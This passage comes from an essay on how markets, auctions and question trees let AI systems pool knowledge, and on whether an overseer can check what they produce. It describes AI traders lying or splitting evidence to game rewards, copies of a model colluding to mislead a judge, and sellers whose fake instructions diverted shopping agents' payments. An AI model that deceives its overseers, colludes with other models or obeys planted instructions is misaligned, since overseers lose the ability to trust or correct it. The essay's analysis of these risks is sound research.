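These amounts train the agents' actions but not their bids. To train the bids, the system goes back to a turn that two agents wanted, lets the runner-up act instead, and plays the task to the end. It then trains the original winner towards whichever bid led to the higher total reward. Agents therefore learn to bid for the good of the group rather than for their own profit. The method also requires a task that can be rewound and played again, which rules out most decisions in a real hospital.

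Xu and colleagues compared teams of three with a single model trained with the same amount of computation. On new test cases, the teams averaged 41.5 against the single model's 20.3 at making tools in Minecraft, 1.23 against 0.52 at steering a robot, and 21.0% against 9.0% at answering research questions. These averages are more persuasive than best runs would be, but each team had three sets of trained parameters, compared with one for the single model.

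In Minecraft, the choice of who acts mattered a great deal. When the agents took turns in a fixed order throughout training, their reward reached about 15. When they bid for turns but random numbers replaced their bids in dividing the reward, it reached about 31. The full system reached about 42. Removing auctions from the economy for company filings had only a small effect, perhaps because the Minecraft agents, unlike those in that economy, could adjust their bids to the situation.

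Xu and colleagues did not compare the auction with a central controller trained on the same games to choose which agent acts. They did test three other ways of coordinating the trained agents, and the best scored 25.4. But the agents had learned their skills while bidding for turns, which put the alternatives at a disadvantage.

These agents come closer to having dispersed knowledge. The agent that specialises in crafting has a skill that resembles tacit knowledge, because it is stored in the agent's parameters and no prompt describes it. The agent's bid can show that the skill would be useful now. A controller that had watched enough games might learn the same thing, though, and nobody has shown that it would learn less than the bids convey. A larger group can also help without adding knowledge. When Xu and colleagues used four copies of each agent, the chance of making a wooden pickaxe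 in at least one of three attempts rose from about 78% to 97%.

So no one has shown that either system keeps knowledge that a planner would have lost. *Economy of Minds* is mostly a search over prompts that uses payments to help choose which ones to keep. In the later system, agents learn skills and turn-taking together. Both let an agent act before anyone asks it a question, but a shared workspace of the kind Polanyi described also does this, without bids.

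## Betting on the answer instead of splitting the question

A prediction market also lets people contribute before anyone asks them, so the hospital technician who knows about the part can buy the contract on a long outage. But she needs someone to take the other side of the trade, and a hospital may have nobody who wants to.

### A program that always trades

The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with a program that will buy or sell at any time. Its prices come from a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule:

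*C* = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)).

Here *q*ᵢ is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome *i*, and each share pays $1 if that outcome happens. A trader who buys shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of a share in outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1. The market's sponsor chooses *b*, which controls how many shares it takes to move the price.

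Suppose the claim is that the scanner will have a long outage, and *b* is 100.

1. Before anyone trades, both share counts are zero. *C* is 100 × ln 2, or $69.3, and the price of "yes" is 0.5.
2. A trader buys 138.6 "yes" shares. Since exp(1.386) is 4, the price is now 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.
3. *C* has risen to 100 × ln 5, or $160.9, so the trader pays the difference of $91.6.
4. If the claim turns out true, the trader collects $138.6 and is $47.0 better off. If it turns out false, the trader loses the $91.6.

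A trader who believes the chance is 80% does best by stopping at 0.8:

| Where the trader stops | Gain if true | Loss if false | Average gain if the chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $33.6 | $51.1 | $16.7 |
| 0.8 | $47.0 | $91.6 | $19.3 |
| 0.9 | $58.8 | $160.9 | $14.8 |

Galanis explains in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) that a trader who cares only about the average gain from the current trade moves the price to their own estimate, whatever the price was before.

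The traders' combined profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome. If one person moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 and another moves it from 0.8 to 0.9, they gain $58.8 between them if the claim is true, the same as one person who made the whole move. The sponsor pays this profit, but if the price starts at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.3, however many people trade. With *b* at 1,000, it would take more money to move the price, but the sponsor would risk $693.

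### Pooling clues in a laboratory

In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1983, published in a journal in 1988), Plott and Sunder tested whether trading can reveal something that no trader knows. Smith's trading experiments had given each person a private value for a good. Plott and Sunder instead gave traders clues about a shared fact, whether the state of the world was X, Y or Z. If it was X, half the traders learned that it wasn't Y and the other half learned that it wasn't Z. Together the two groups had enough information to identify X, but they could communicate only by trading.

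In one version, a certificate was equally likely to pay 50, 240 or 490 francs (the experiment's currency). Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, work through the case where the true value is 50. Traders who know it isn't 240 value the certificate at 270, the average of 50 and 490. Those who know it isn't 490 value it at 145. Anyone who knew it wasn't 50 would pay up to 365, so if nobody bids between 270 and 365, everyone can infer that nobody has that clue and that the value must be 50. Traders who ignored what others were doing would instead push the price to 270.

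Plott and Sunder ran three kinds of market. When a single certificate paid different traders different amounts, prices mostly failed to reveal the state. In one such market, there was still no sign after 17 rounds that prices differed by state. Traders didn't know one another's payments, so they couldn't tell whether a high bid came from someone with a useful clue or someone who would receive more.

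The other two kinds of market worked well. In one, the certificate paid everyone the same, and in the other, people could trade a separate claim on each state. A trader who knows that the state isn't Y can safely offer to sell claims on Y, and this gives the other traders information about the state. The first move was an offer of this kind in 12 of 18 rounds, compared with the one in five that Plott and Sunder would have expected by chance.

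These findings should favor ordinary prediction markets, because their contracts pay everyone the same. But when Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful designs with 144 people and four times as much data, they largely failed to reproduce the results. In the 2020 version of their paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, they report that a new design combining features of the old ones pooled the clues reliably, but they conclude that pooling is fragile and occurs only in limited circumstances.

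Galanis cites a still more discouraging result from Page and Siemroth, who analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies. Prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the traders' private information, which is the kind an asker risks missing.

### Markets outside the laboratory

Prediction markets have a better record in practice. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), they were closer than polls to the result 74% of the time over five American presidential elections. This shows that markets forecast well, but it doesn't show that they find facts only one person knows, because traders can read the polls too.

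Company markets are more relevant, since employees know things their managers don't. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. Despite few traders, small prizes and employees who might want a project to look healthy, the markets beat the forecasts of the companies' own experts, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25%. Google's prices were too optimistic, though such errors generally shrank as traders gained experience.

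This is some of the best evidence for betting rather than asking, because it compares a market with a central forecaster. It doesn't show how well the experts would have done if they had interviewed the employees first.

Traders can also move a price for bad reasons. Galanis describes a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shifted the prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large, biased trader among others who partly follow the price and considers how long the distortion can last.

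### Language models as traders

Galanis gave three language-model agents private clues and let them trade in turn, using Hanson's rule with *b* set to 100. There were three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the agents knew how the facts determined the answer. In the easiest markets, each agent knew one fact, and the answer was yes if at least two facts were true. If the first agent's fact is true, it should move the price to 0.75. The second agent can work out from this price that the first agent's fact is true. If its own fact is also true, it should move the price to 1.

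The hardest markets required much more reasoning about other agents. The answer was yes only if exactly two facts were true, and each agent knew every fact except one. In reality all three were true, so the answer was no:

1. The first agent sees that facts B and C are true. The answer depends on A, so it sets the price at 0.5. This tells the others that B and C aren't both false, because the price would then be 0.
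2. The second agent sees that A and C are true. The answer depends on B, so it leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been false, the second agent could have worked out the answer, so the unchanged price shows that C is true.
3. The third agent sees that A and B are true. It now also knows C, and should move the price to 0.

Galanis ran the first 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets that finished within 0.1 of the correct price.

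| Difficulty | Four most capable teams, January | Newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard markets, better models mostly avoided confident mistakes without finding the answer. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of these markets ended with a price close to the wrong answer, compared with 10.4% in April. But two thirds of the April markets ended near 0.5, and an administrator can't learn the answer from such a price. Even stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

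In some markets the agents could post public comments. All three could have found the answer by stating their clues honestly, but comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. The agents often withheld their clues, and their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes. An agent that can profit by trading on a fact has a reason to keep it private, at least until it has finished trading. In HiddenBench, by contrast, groups that had to attach everything they knew to their first message usually found the answer.

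Trading last was also an advantage. Galanis calculates that if every agent reasoned perfectly and traded on its current estimate, the third would earn an average of £52, compared with £9 for the first and £14 for the second. In the January markets, the first two agents lost money on average. Real traders in their position might wait for others to move the price or stop trading.

The experiment shows that language models can pool simple clues through prices alone. But an asker who knew there were three facts could have asked for each one, so the experiment doesn't show that models should pool clues this way.

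### Who pays for a costly fact

The technician already knows about the part, but other facts take work to discover. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that a price can't reveal everything if information is costly. If it did, people could read the answer from the price for free, and nobody would pay to find it out. But then the price would contain no information, and somebody could profit by investigating. The market can reach equilibrium only if prices reveal little enough for investigators to recover their costs. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random changes in supply keep prices from revealing everything, because other traders can't tell whether the price moved because supply changed or because somebody knows something.

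Hanson's rule determines how much someone can earn by investigating. Suppose an engineer could find out for certain whether the scanner will fail. With *b* at 100 and the price at 0.5, she would earn about $69.3 whichever answer she found. If the price were 0.8 and correctly reflected what everyone knows, she would earn $22.3 four times out of five and $160.9 the other time, an average of $50.0. At 0.9, the average would be only $32.5. If the inspection costs $40, she will do it at 0.8 but not at 0.9, so the price can stay at 0.9 even though an inspection would settle the question.

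Competition between investigators makes this worse. If two engineers could do the inspection, the first to trade would take the whole reward, so each might skip the inspection for fear of being second. Corgnet and colleagues note that prices were wrong in several laboratory studies where traders had to pay for information.

The sponsor can raise *b* to 200, which makes the engineer's average reward $65.0 at a price of 0.9, enough to cover the inspection. But the sponsor has to decide how much to spend without knowing what there is to discover or what it would cost to discover it. An asker who doesn't know about the part has a similar problem choosing questions, though the sponsor doesn't have to guess what the fact is about. Copies with a shared goal wouldn't need personal profit to investigate, but they would still need to know whether the answer was worth the computing time.

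### Hubinger's training scheme

A bet also needs a trusted way to settle it. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) settles it by what a person ends up believing. One model, the predictor, plays the part of the program that quotes prices. The other, the trader, tries to move those prices with arguments. For a yes-or-no question, training goes like this:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the person will finally answer yes.
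2. The trader writes a message intended to change the predictor's next estimate as much as possible. It can put questions to the predictor while it works out what to write.
3. The predictor reads the message and gives a new estimate. The two repeat these steps until the estimate stops moving or they run out of rounds.
4. The person reads all the messages and gives a probability.
5. Training penalises the predictor for the gap between each of its estimates and the person's final view. It rewards the trader for how far each message moved the next estimate.

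Suppose the question is whether to replace the scanner, and the predictor starts at 20%. The trader produces the supplier's letter about the part, and the estimate rises to 70%. The trader then shows that another company makes the same part, and the estimate falls to 40%. No further evidence changes the estimate, so the person settles on 40%. The trader has earned 50 points for the first change and 30 for the second. Over many such questions, the predictor should learn to give the final figure immediately, because the trader can earn points from any other figure.

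Developers then keep the predictor and discard the trader. The person sees the reasons for an answer during training, but the finished predictor gives only a probability. Hubinger therefore describes an extended version in which the predictor writes the full answer the person would give.

The trader in the example earned 80 points although the estimate ended only 20 points from where it began. Under Hanson's rule, making both moves alone would have earned no more than going straight to 40%. Rewarding all movement gives the trader an incentive to spread its information over several messages. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar whenever their information changed your mind, and Christiano gave up on the idea because the liar could earn most by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger's answer is to have the trader maximize only the reward for its current message, so that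 it presents everything that pushes in one direction together. He considers this an advantage because he expects it to be easier to check that a model isn't planning ahead at all than to check how far ahead it is planning.

The trader might also lie, so Hubinger would let it question a saved copy of its earlier self and inspect how that copy produced a message. Exposing a lie would change the estimate a lot and so earn the trader a large reward. If it always caught its own lies, it would have nothing to gain from telling them.

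This scheme lets the trader bring up a fact that nobody asked about, which deals with one of the asker's problems. But it doesn't deal with dispersed knowledge, because there is only one trader. If the supplier's letter is in a filing cabinet the trader can't open, the final estimate won't reflect it.

### The dispute over summing numbers

Hubinger developed his market-making scheme from AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. A critic replied to his post that market making could handle only a smaller class of problems than debate, because it corresponded to the complexity class NP and debate to PSPACE.

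NP contains problems for which a short piece of evidence can prove that the answer is yes. For example, a large sudoku may be hard to solve, but checking a completed one is easy. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. No single sequence of moves proves this, because the first player needs a good reply to every move the opponent might make. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

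The critic argued that in market making the person has to reach the right conclusion from the trader's messages, so the messages must contain a complete proof. In debate, the person only has to judge which of two arguments is better. The debaters can have a huge tree of supporting claims in mind and show the person only the one path where they disagree.

Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 numbers, and the person can only add two at a time. In a debate, one model states the total and the totals of the two halves. Its opponent says which half is wrong, and they split that half again. After ten splits they reach a single number, which the person can check. The critic argued that in market making, the person has no reason to trust the trader's claim about half the list, so the trader has to show all 1,023 additions.

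Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's own answers. In his proof, the person accepts only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list containing one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is *s*, because the predictor's most likely answer for the first half is *a*, its most likely answer for the second half is *b*, and *a* + *b* = *s*.

If the predictor gets a single number wrong, the trader can exploit this with the first argument, so a predictor that can't be exploited gets all single numbers right. Suppose it also gets every list shorter than *N* right. Then its answers for the two halves of a list of *N* numbers are correct, and if its answer for the whole list differs from their sum, the trader can point this out and earn a reward. A predictor that can't be exploited must therefore get the whole list right too, and by the same reasoning every longer list.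 For example, if a predictor outputs 17 for the list 3, 5, 2, 6 but 8 for each pair, the trader can point out that the pairs add up to 16.

So the person never has to check more than one addition, however long the list is. Hubinger later suggested that the argument extends to every problem a computer can solve at all, which would put market making ahead of debate.

But the proof works by splitting the sum in half, so the market also relies on decomposition. "What is the total of the first half?" is the sort of subquestion an asker would write, and the predictor answers it as the model does in iterated amplification. Someone still has to know that the problem can be divided this way, which is easy to see for a sum.

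The proof's guarantee also depends on a restriction that removes what made betting attractive. The person must ignore everything except the two permitted arguments, so a trader who knew that one of the numbers was a misprint could not say so.

Another example from the discussion shows how much the guarantee matters. Suppose a person wants to know how many of 1,000 coins landed heads, but can look at only ten and counts each unseen coin as half a head. The predictor and the trader can see all the coins, and 600 are heads. Whichever ten the trader reveals, the person's answer will be between 495 and 505. The predictor has to forecast that answer, so it will predict about 500 instead of 600. Splitting the question into a separate count for each half of the coins would fix this, as it does for sums.

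### Arguments that go round in circles

The critic also objected that Hubinger's method has the person trust answers they can't verify. Suppose the predictor gives the answers 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. The trader can defend each answer by citing the other. Both are wrong but consistent with each other, and with much longer sums the person might be able to check only that consistency. In the hospital, the predictor's answers might be that the part won't fail because the engineers aren't worried, and that the engineers aren't worried because the part won't fail.

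Halving a list avoids circular reasoning because each claim depends only on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers that the person can see. Hubinger thought a person could in theory arrange this for anything a computer can work out. The critic doubted that people could do it in practice, because for most questions it isn't clear which of two claims is simpler, such as whether the engineers are worried or whether the part will fail.

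Other replies suggested that circles might not survive training, because a false answer can have many true arguments against it and any one of them can break the circle. Another participant argued that a person who knows how the system works will trust the predictor more on simple cases, so correct answers will gradually spread from simple cases to harder ones. Hubinger also proposed working through some of the subquestions during training instead of relying on the predictor's answers, which would probably help but is a return to ordinary decomposition.

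Iterated amplification and HCH have the same weakness. Someone in an HCH tree who has to add 100 and 100 might ask a copy for 2 × 100. If that copy asks another for 100 + 100, and the last one guesses 150, the wrong answer gets passed back up the tree. In a debate, the opponent can see the whole path and so can point out a short circular argument. The critic seems right that this favours debate. Neither side had experimental results, and both said they would like to see some.

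### A test with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The same model played both predictor and trader. As predictor, it gave a claim, its reasons and a probability. As trader, it wrote one sentence intended to move that probability as far as possible without making anything up. The exchange ended when the predictor had given ten judgements or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the predictor's last judgement with that of its first.

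The table shows the average change in the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral common sense (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Medium-sized Qwen models gained the most, and the one with 8 billion parameters improved by 11 to 18 points on every test. Gho and colleagues suggest that such models can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to benefit from them. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, got slightly worse on four of the five tests.

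These gains may have little to do with markets. Reconsidering an answer several times might produce some of the improvement by itself, and the experiment has no comparison that tests this. Gho and colleagues also claim up to 8% higher accuracy than debate, but they give no table or set-up for that comparison. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 as settled even though the predictor has switched from no to yes.

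The experiment also leaves out most of Hubinger's scheme. Gho and colleagues gave the models instructions but didn't train them, so the trader got no reward for moving the estimate and the predictor got no penalty for being wrong. The predictor gave its own opinion instead of forecasting a person's. The same model played both roles, so the trader and the predictor had the same knowledge. To test whether market making brings out facts that nobody asked for, an experiment would have to give the trader a document that the predictor hadn't seen, and compare the result with what an asker could learn by questioning the trader.

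## Whether an overseer can check what a market produces

A market could bring out every relevant fact and still leave an overseer (the person responsible for the AI system) unable to tell whether its answer is right, because a price gives only a conclusion. A tree of subquestions at least has small steps to check. Hayek saw it as a strength of markets that buyers of tin don't need to know the reasons behind its price, but an overseer is looking for mistakes that someone else may have made, perhaps deliberately.

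### What the records show

Suppose the hospital has tried all three methods for some years, and the administrator wants to know how far to trust the latest result.

| What she has | What she can check | What she can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| A tree of subquestions | Whether each answer follows from the ones below it | Whether a question that nobody asked would have changed the result |
| A record of bids | Whether the best bid won, and whether workers who claimed a 90% chance succeeded nine times in ten | Whether this worker's answer is right |
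| A market probability | Whether claims priced at 60 cents came true about 60% of the time | Which facts moved the price, and whether they were true |

An overseer can check any step in a question tree, but she can't check every step if the tree is large. Ought's thought experiment had 10,100 assistants. If one of them makes a mistake and she rereads 100 answers at random, she has about a 1% chance of finding it. A second model that points to the weakest step, as in debate, would improve her odds.

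An overseer can judge a market's prices by past results, but only with many of them. If prices are accurate and 100 contracts close at 60 cents, between 50 and 70 of the claims will usually come true. A hundred results therefore aren't enough to distinguish an accurate market from one whose prices are five points too high. Prices that match outcomes on average also don't show that traders used everything people knew. If one scanner in ten has a long outage each year, a market that prices every scanner's outage contract at 10 cents will look perfectly accurate, even if no technician has ever traded in it.

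### Who decides which bets won

These records are useful only if someone establishes what was true. For the scanner, the hospital can wait a year and count the days. But people proposed decomposition for questions that nobody can judge unaided, such as whether a transit design is good. A contract on such a question can't pay out until somebody judges it, so settling the contract seems to require the answer that the overseer wanted from the market.

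Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed betting markets on scientific disputes, with the bets settled by later judges who know more. He thinks people would agree on most questions of fact if they studied them long enough. Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915, and geologists accepted it in the 1960s. Hanson suggests that Wegener could have opened a market on the theory for geologists to judge after a century. Wegener or his children could have sold his contracts at a profit as the evidence built up, without waiting for the verdict.

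To keep the judges honest and careful, Hanson would use part of their fee to buy contracts that pay out if a later, more expensive panel upholds their decision. But no one reviews the last panel, and an overseer who must act soon can't wait for a later panel's verdict.

### Betting on what a judge would conclude

Christiano, in *Of arguments and wagers* (2020), a proposal he first wrote in 2014, has people bet on what a judge would believe after hearing the argument. Hubinger's market making settles its bets in much the same way, but Christiano's judge doesn't have to hear every argument. In the hospital, it might work like this:

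1. An engineer wants to replace the scanner and an accountant wants to wait. Each is more than two-thirds sure that the administrator would agree with them if she heard both sides.
2. Hearing them would take an hour, which she values at $100. She offers each of them a bet that pays $100 if she ends up agreeing with them and costs them $200 if she doesn't.
3. If both accept, she hears the argument. Whichever side she takes, she pays one of them $100 and collects $200 from the other. She earns $100 for her hour and has no financial reason to favour either side.
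4. If they won't both bet on those terms, she looks for odds that both find nearly acceptable, and uses those odds as her estimate without hearing the argument.

She therefore spends time only where informed people disagree enough to pay for it. They can bet in the same way on smaller claims within the argument. In Christiano's example, two experts disagree about how many trees there are in North America. They split the total by country, then by region, until they disagree about a single hill, where somebody can count the trees. This is also decomposition, but people who know the subject choose where to split, and they follow only the branch they disagree about.

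A commenter objected that the odds would depend on which expert was richer or more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that it is enough if one side will risk as much as the judge's time is worth. Otherwise, the judge can give both sides a budget of minutes of her attention to bet with. If there are *N* similar claims, he suggests staking at most 1/√*N* of the total budget on each. With 100 claims and an hour of attention, the limit is six minutes per claim, so the hour can back claims that would take ten hours to check. But after 100 even bets of six minutes, a bettor is typically about 60 minutes up or down by luck alone, which is the whole budget, so the stakes should probably be well below this limit.

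The same commenter worried that two AI experts could agree to mislead the judge. Christiano answered that the scheme works if at least one expert argues for the truth, and that some experts will have that goal. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, he accepts that collusion is a significant concern if the agents' only goal is to collect points. The risk of collusion is a serious weakness if both experts are copies of one model, since each could predict what the other would say.

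### Checking one claim in a hundred

The judge can also save time by checking claims at random. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards*, which traces the idea to conversations with Christiano, considers how to pay for hundreds of small edits to a Wikipedia page when judging an edit may cost more than the edit is worth. The payer evaluates each edit with probability ε, pays *r*/ε for an evaluated edit worth *r*, and pays nothing for the rest. On average, contributors receive what their edits are worth.

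The same method works for bets. Suppose workers make 1,000 claims and gain $1 for each true one and lose $1 for each false one. A full check costs $200, so checking them all would cost $200,000. If the overseer checks one in a hundred and multiplies its stakes by a hundred, she makes about ten checks for $2,000. A worker who is 90% sure of a claim expects to gain the same amount either way:

0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.80

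0.01 × (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100) = $0.80.

This assumes that workers care only about their average gain. A worker who makes 100 such claims expects $80, but there is a 37% chance that the overseer checks none of them and the worker gets nothing. The standard deviation is about $100, compared with $6 if the overseer checks everything. Most people would want extra pay to accept that risk. AI developers could train models to care only about the average, but such variable rewards would slow training.

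It also assumes that workers can pay when they lose. Someone with only $20 can gain $100 from a checked claim but lose at most $20, so she profits on average from any claim that has more than a one-in-six chance of being true. To prevent this, the overseer could demand a $100 deposit for each claim. A worker with 100 open claims would then have to put up $10,000 to make bets that average $1 each.

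Hanson had a similar idea for markets too small to pay a judge. Suppose traders have put $10 into a market where a tenth of the money may be spent on judging, but the judge charges $5. The $10 is gambled on a one-in-five chance of $50. If the gamble wins, every contract is worth five times as much, and a tenth of the $50 pays the judge. If it loses, the contracts are worthless, so there is no need for a judge.

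These methods reduce how often someone has to establish the truth, but they don't make establishing it easier. If the overseer can't manage even one full check, multiplying the stakes doesn't help. The workers also must not be able to guess which claims she will check, or they can be careful with only those.

### Selling a fact without giving it away

An overseer who wants reasons as well as a price could offer to pay for the reasons. But Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. If the technician tells the administrator about the part, the administrator can use the information without paying her, but if she only says that she knows something important, the administrator can't tell whether it is worth $5 or $5,000.

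A betting market can avoid this problem. Hanson imagines a laboratory that spends about $300,000 to measure the mass of a particle. Traders see a 4% chance that the mass is above a certain level, but the measurement shows that the chance is at most 0.1%. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, then publishes its result. When the price has fallen to 0.7%, it starts selling its bets and makes $400,000. Nobody has to buy the result unseen, and everyone can read it. But the laboratory first has to convince other traders that the measurement is sound. If it can't, it has to sell its bets at a loss or wait for the judges to settle them.

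The administrator could also have a copy of an AI model read the technician's report and answer only whether it is worth the price, then erase the copy. This isn't possible with a human reader, and it still relies on the model's judgement. Copies with a shared goal would avoid the problem altogether, since they would share facts without payment.

### Language models as shoppers and sellers

If AI agents do the buying, the overseer also has to know whether they choose well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which some language-model agents acted for customers and others for contractors or Mexican restaurants. A restaurant customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and an order that lacked either was worthless to them. The customers' agents had to search for businesses, ask about prices and amenities, compare offers and pay.

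GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. They did so by asking for details that only the sellers had, which supports the case for markets. But when the agents had to search for themselves, getting 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

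The agents also strongly preferred the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 had the least biased result, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sellers would gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell. This may go too far, because the offers may have been identical, as the three businesses were in a related test of whether the order of search results mattered. If so, taking the first offer did the customer no harm. But the bias would matter a great deal if the technician's fact arrived after a quick and plausible answer.

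Some sellers tried to manipulate the shopping agents with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and the fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest seller. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates of manipulation are probably out of date. The experiment still shows that a market's answer depends on how well the buyers resist persuasion, which an overseer can't see from a list of sales.

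### Persuasive errors in a tree

A tree has a similar weakness, even if every worker is honest. In his 2022 exchange with Dai, Wentworth imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores the subquestion and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is catchy, the next person passes it up whether or not it is correct. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and people at each level choose which to pass on, so the one that reaches the top may be there because it is catchy.

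Suppose 1,000 workers report to askers in groups of ten, and each asker passes the most convincing of ten answers to the next level. After three levels, one answer is left. If each worker's answer has a one in a thousand chance of being false but more convincing than any true one, the final answer will be false 63% of the time. If each asker independently catches half of these false answers, the figure drops to about 12%. But if the askers are copies of one person, an argument that fools one of them may fool them all. If half of the false answers fool every copy and the copies catch the rest, the figure is about 39%.

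This makes the danger look worse than it may be, because askers usually combine answers instead of picking one. Wentworth describes a mechanism but has no measurements of it. He also thought people who knew about the problem could watch for it, and he would be more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments. Still, his argument shows that checking each step isn't enough if the person checking finds the same mistakes convincing.

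A market could do better here, because anyone who spots a persuasive error can profit by betting against it. But this works only if the payout depends on the facts. If it depends on what the overseer ends up believing, betting on an error that fools the overseer pays as well as betting on the truth.

### Using a tree and a market together

An asker could keep the tree of subquestions and offer a reward for facts that none of them cover. The administrator could show the workers her draft conclusion and promise $500 for any fact that changes it. If the technician reports one, the administrator can phone the supplier to check it, which is far easier than thinking of the question would have been. The promise means the technician doesn't have to negotiate before revealing the fact, though she does have to trust the administrator to pay.

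The offer could also attract many useless reports. Charging $5 to read each one would discourage them, because anyone with less than a 1% chance of winning the reward would lose money on average. For larger systems, Ought suggests evaluating some contributions thoroughly and using the results to predict what the others are worth, based on each contributor's record and other people's ratings. But contributors may copy whatever features lead to high predictions. If long comments tend to earn more, people will write long, bad comments. Some contributions are also hard to judge out of context. Deleting a paragraph, for example, may be vandalism or the first step in replacing it with a better one.

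A central router could also take bids and correct them for each worker's record, as *Agora* does, and this correction can change who wins. Suppose a task is worth $10 and the buyer pays the price whether or not the worker succeeds. Worker A asks for $2 and claims a 95% chance of success, but has succeeded only 60% of the time when making that claim. Worker B asks for $3 and claims 75%, but has succeeded 80% of the time. The buyer's expected gain is $7.50 from A and $4.50 from B if the claims are right, but $4 from A and $5 from B based on their records.

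Fradkin and Krishnan attribute their market's weaker second run mostly to Gemini, whose overconfident bids crowded out better workers. They propose a score that combines the accuracy of a worker's past forecasts, its reputation on similar tasks, and how often an independent checker accepted its work. An overseer can inspect such a score more easily than a price. But a worker that is reliable on tasks somebody could check may not be reliable on the rest.

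An overseer can also use prices to decide which parts of a tree to read. If a tree rests on 20 claims and traders price 18 of them at 98 cents and two at 55 cents, she can spend most of her hour on those two. She should still check a few of the others at random, because traders that are copies of one model may all be confident in the same false claim.
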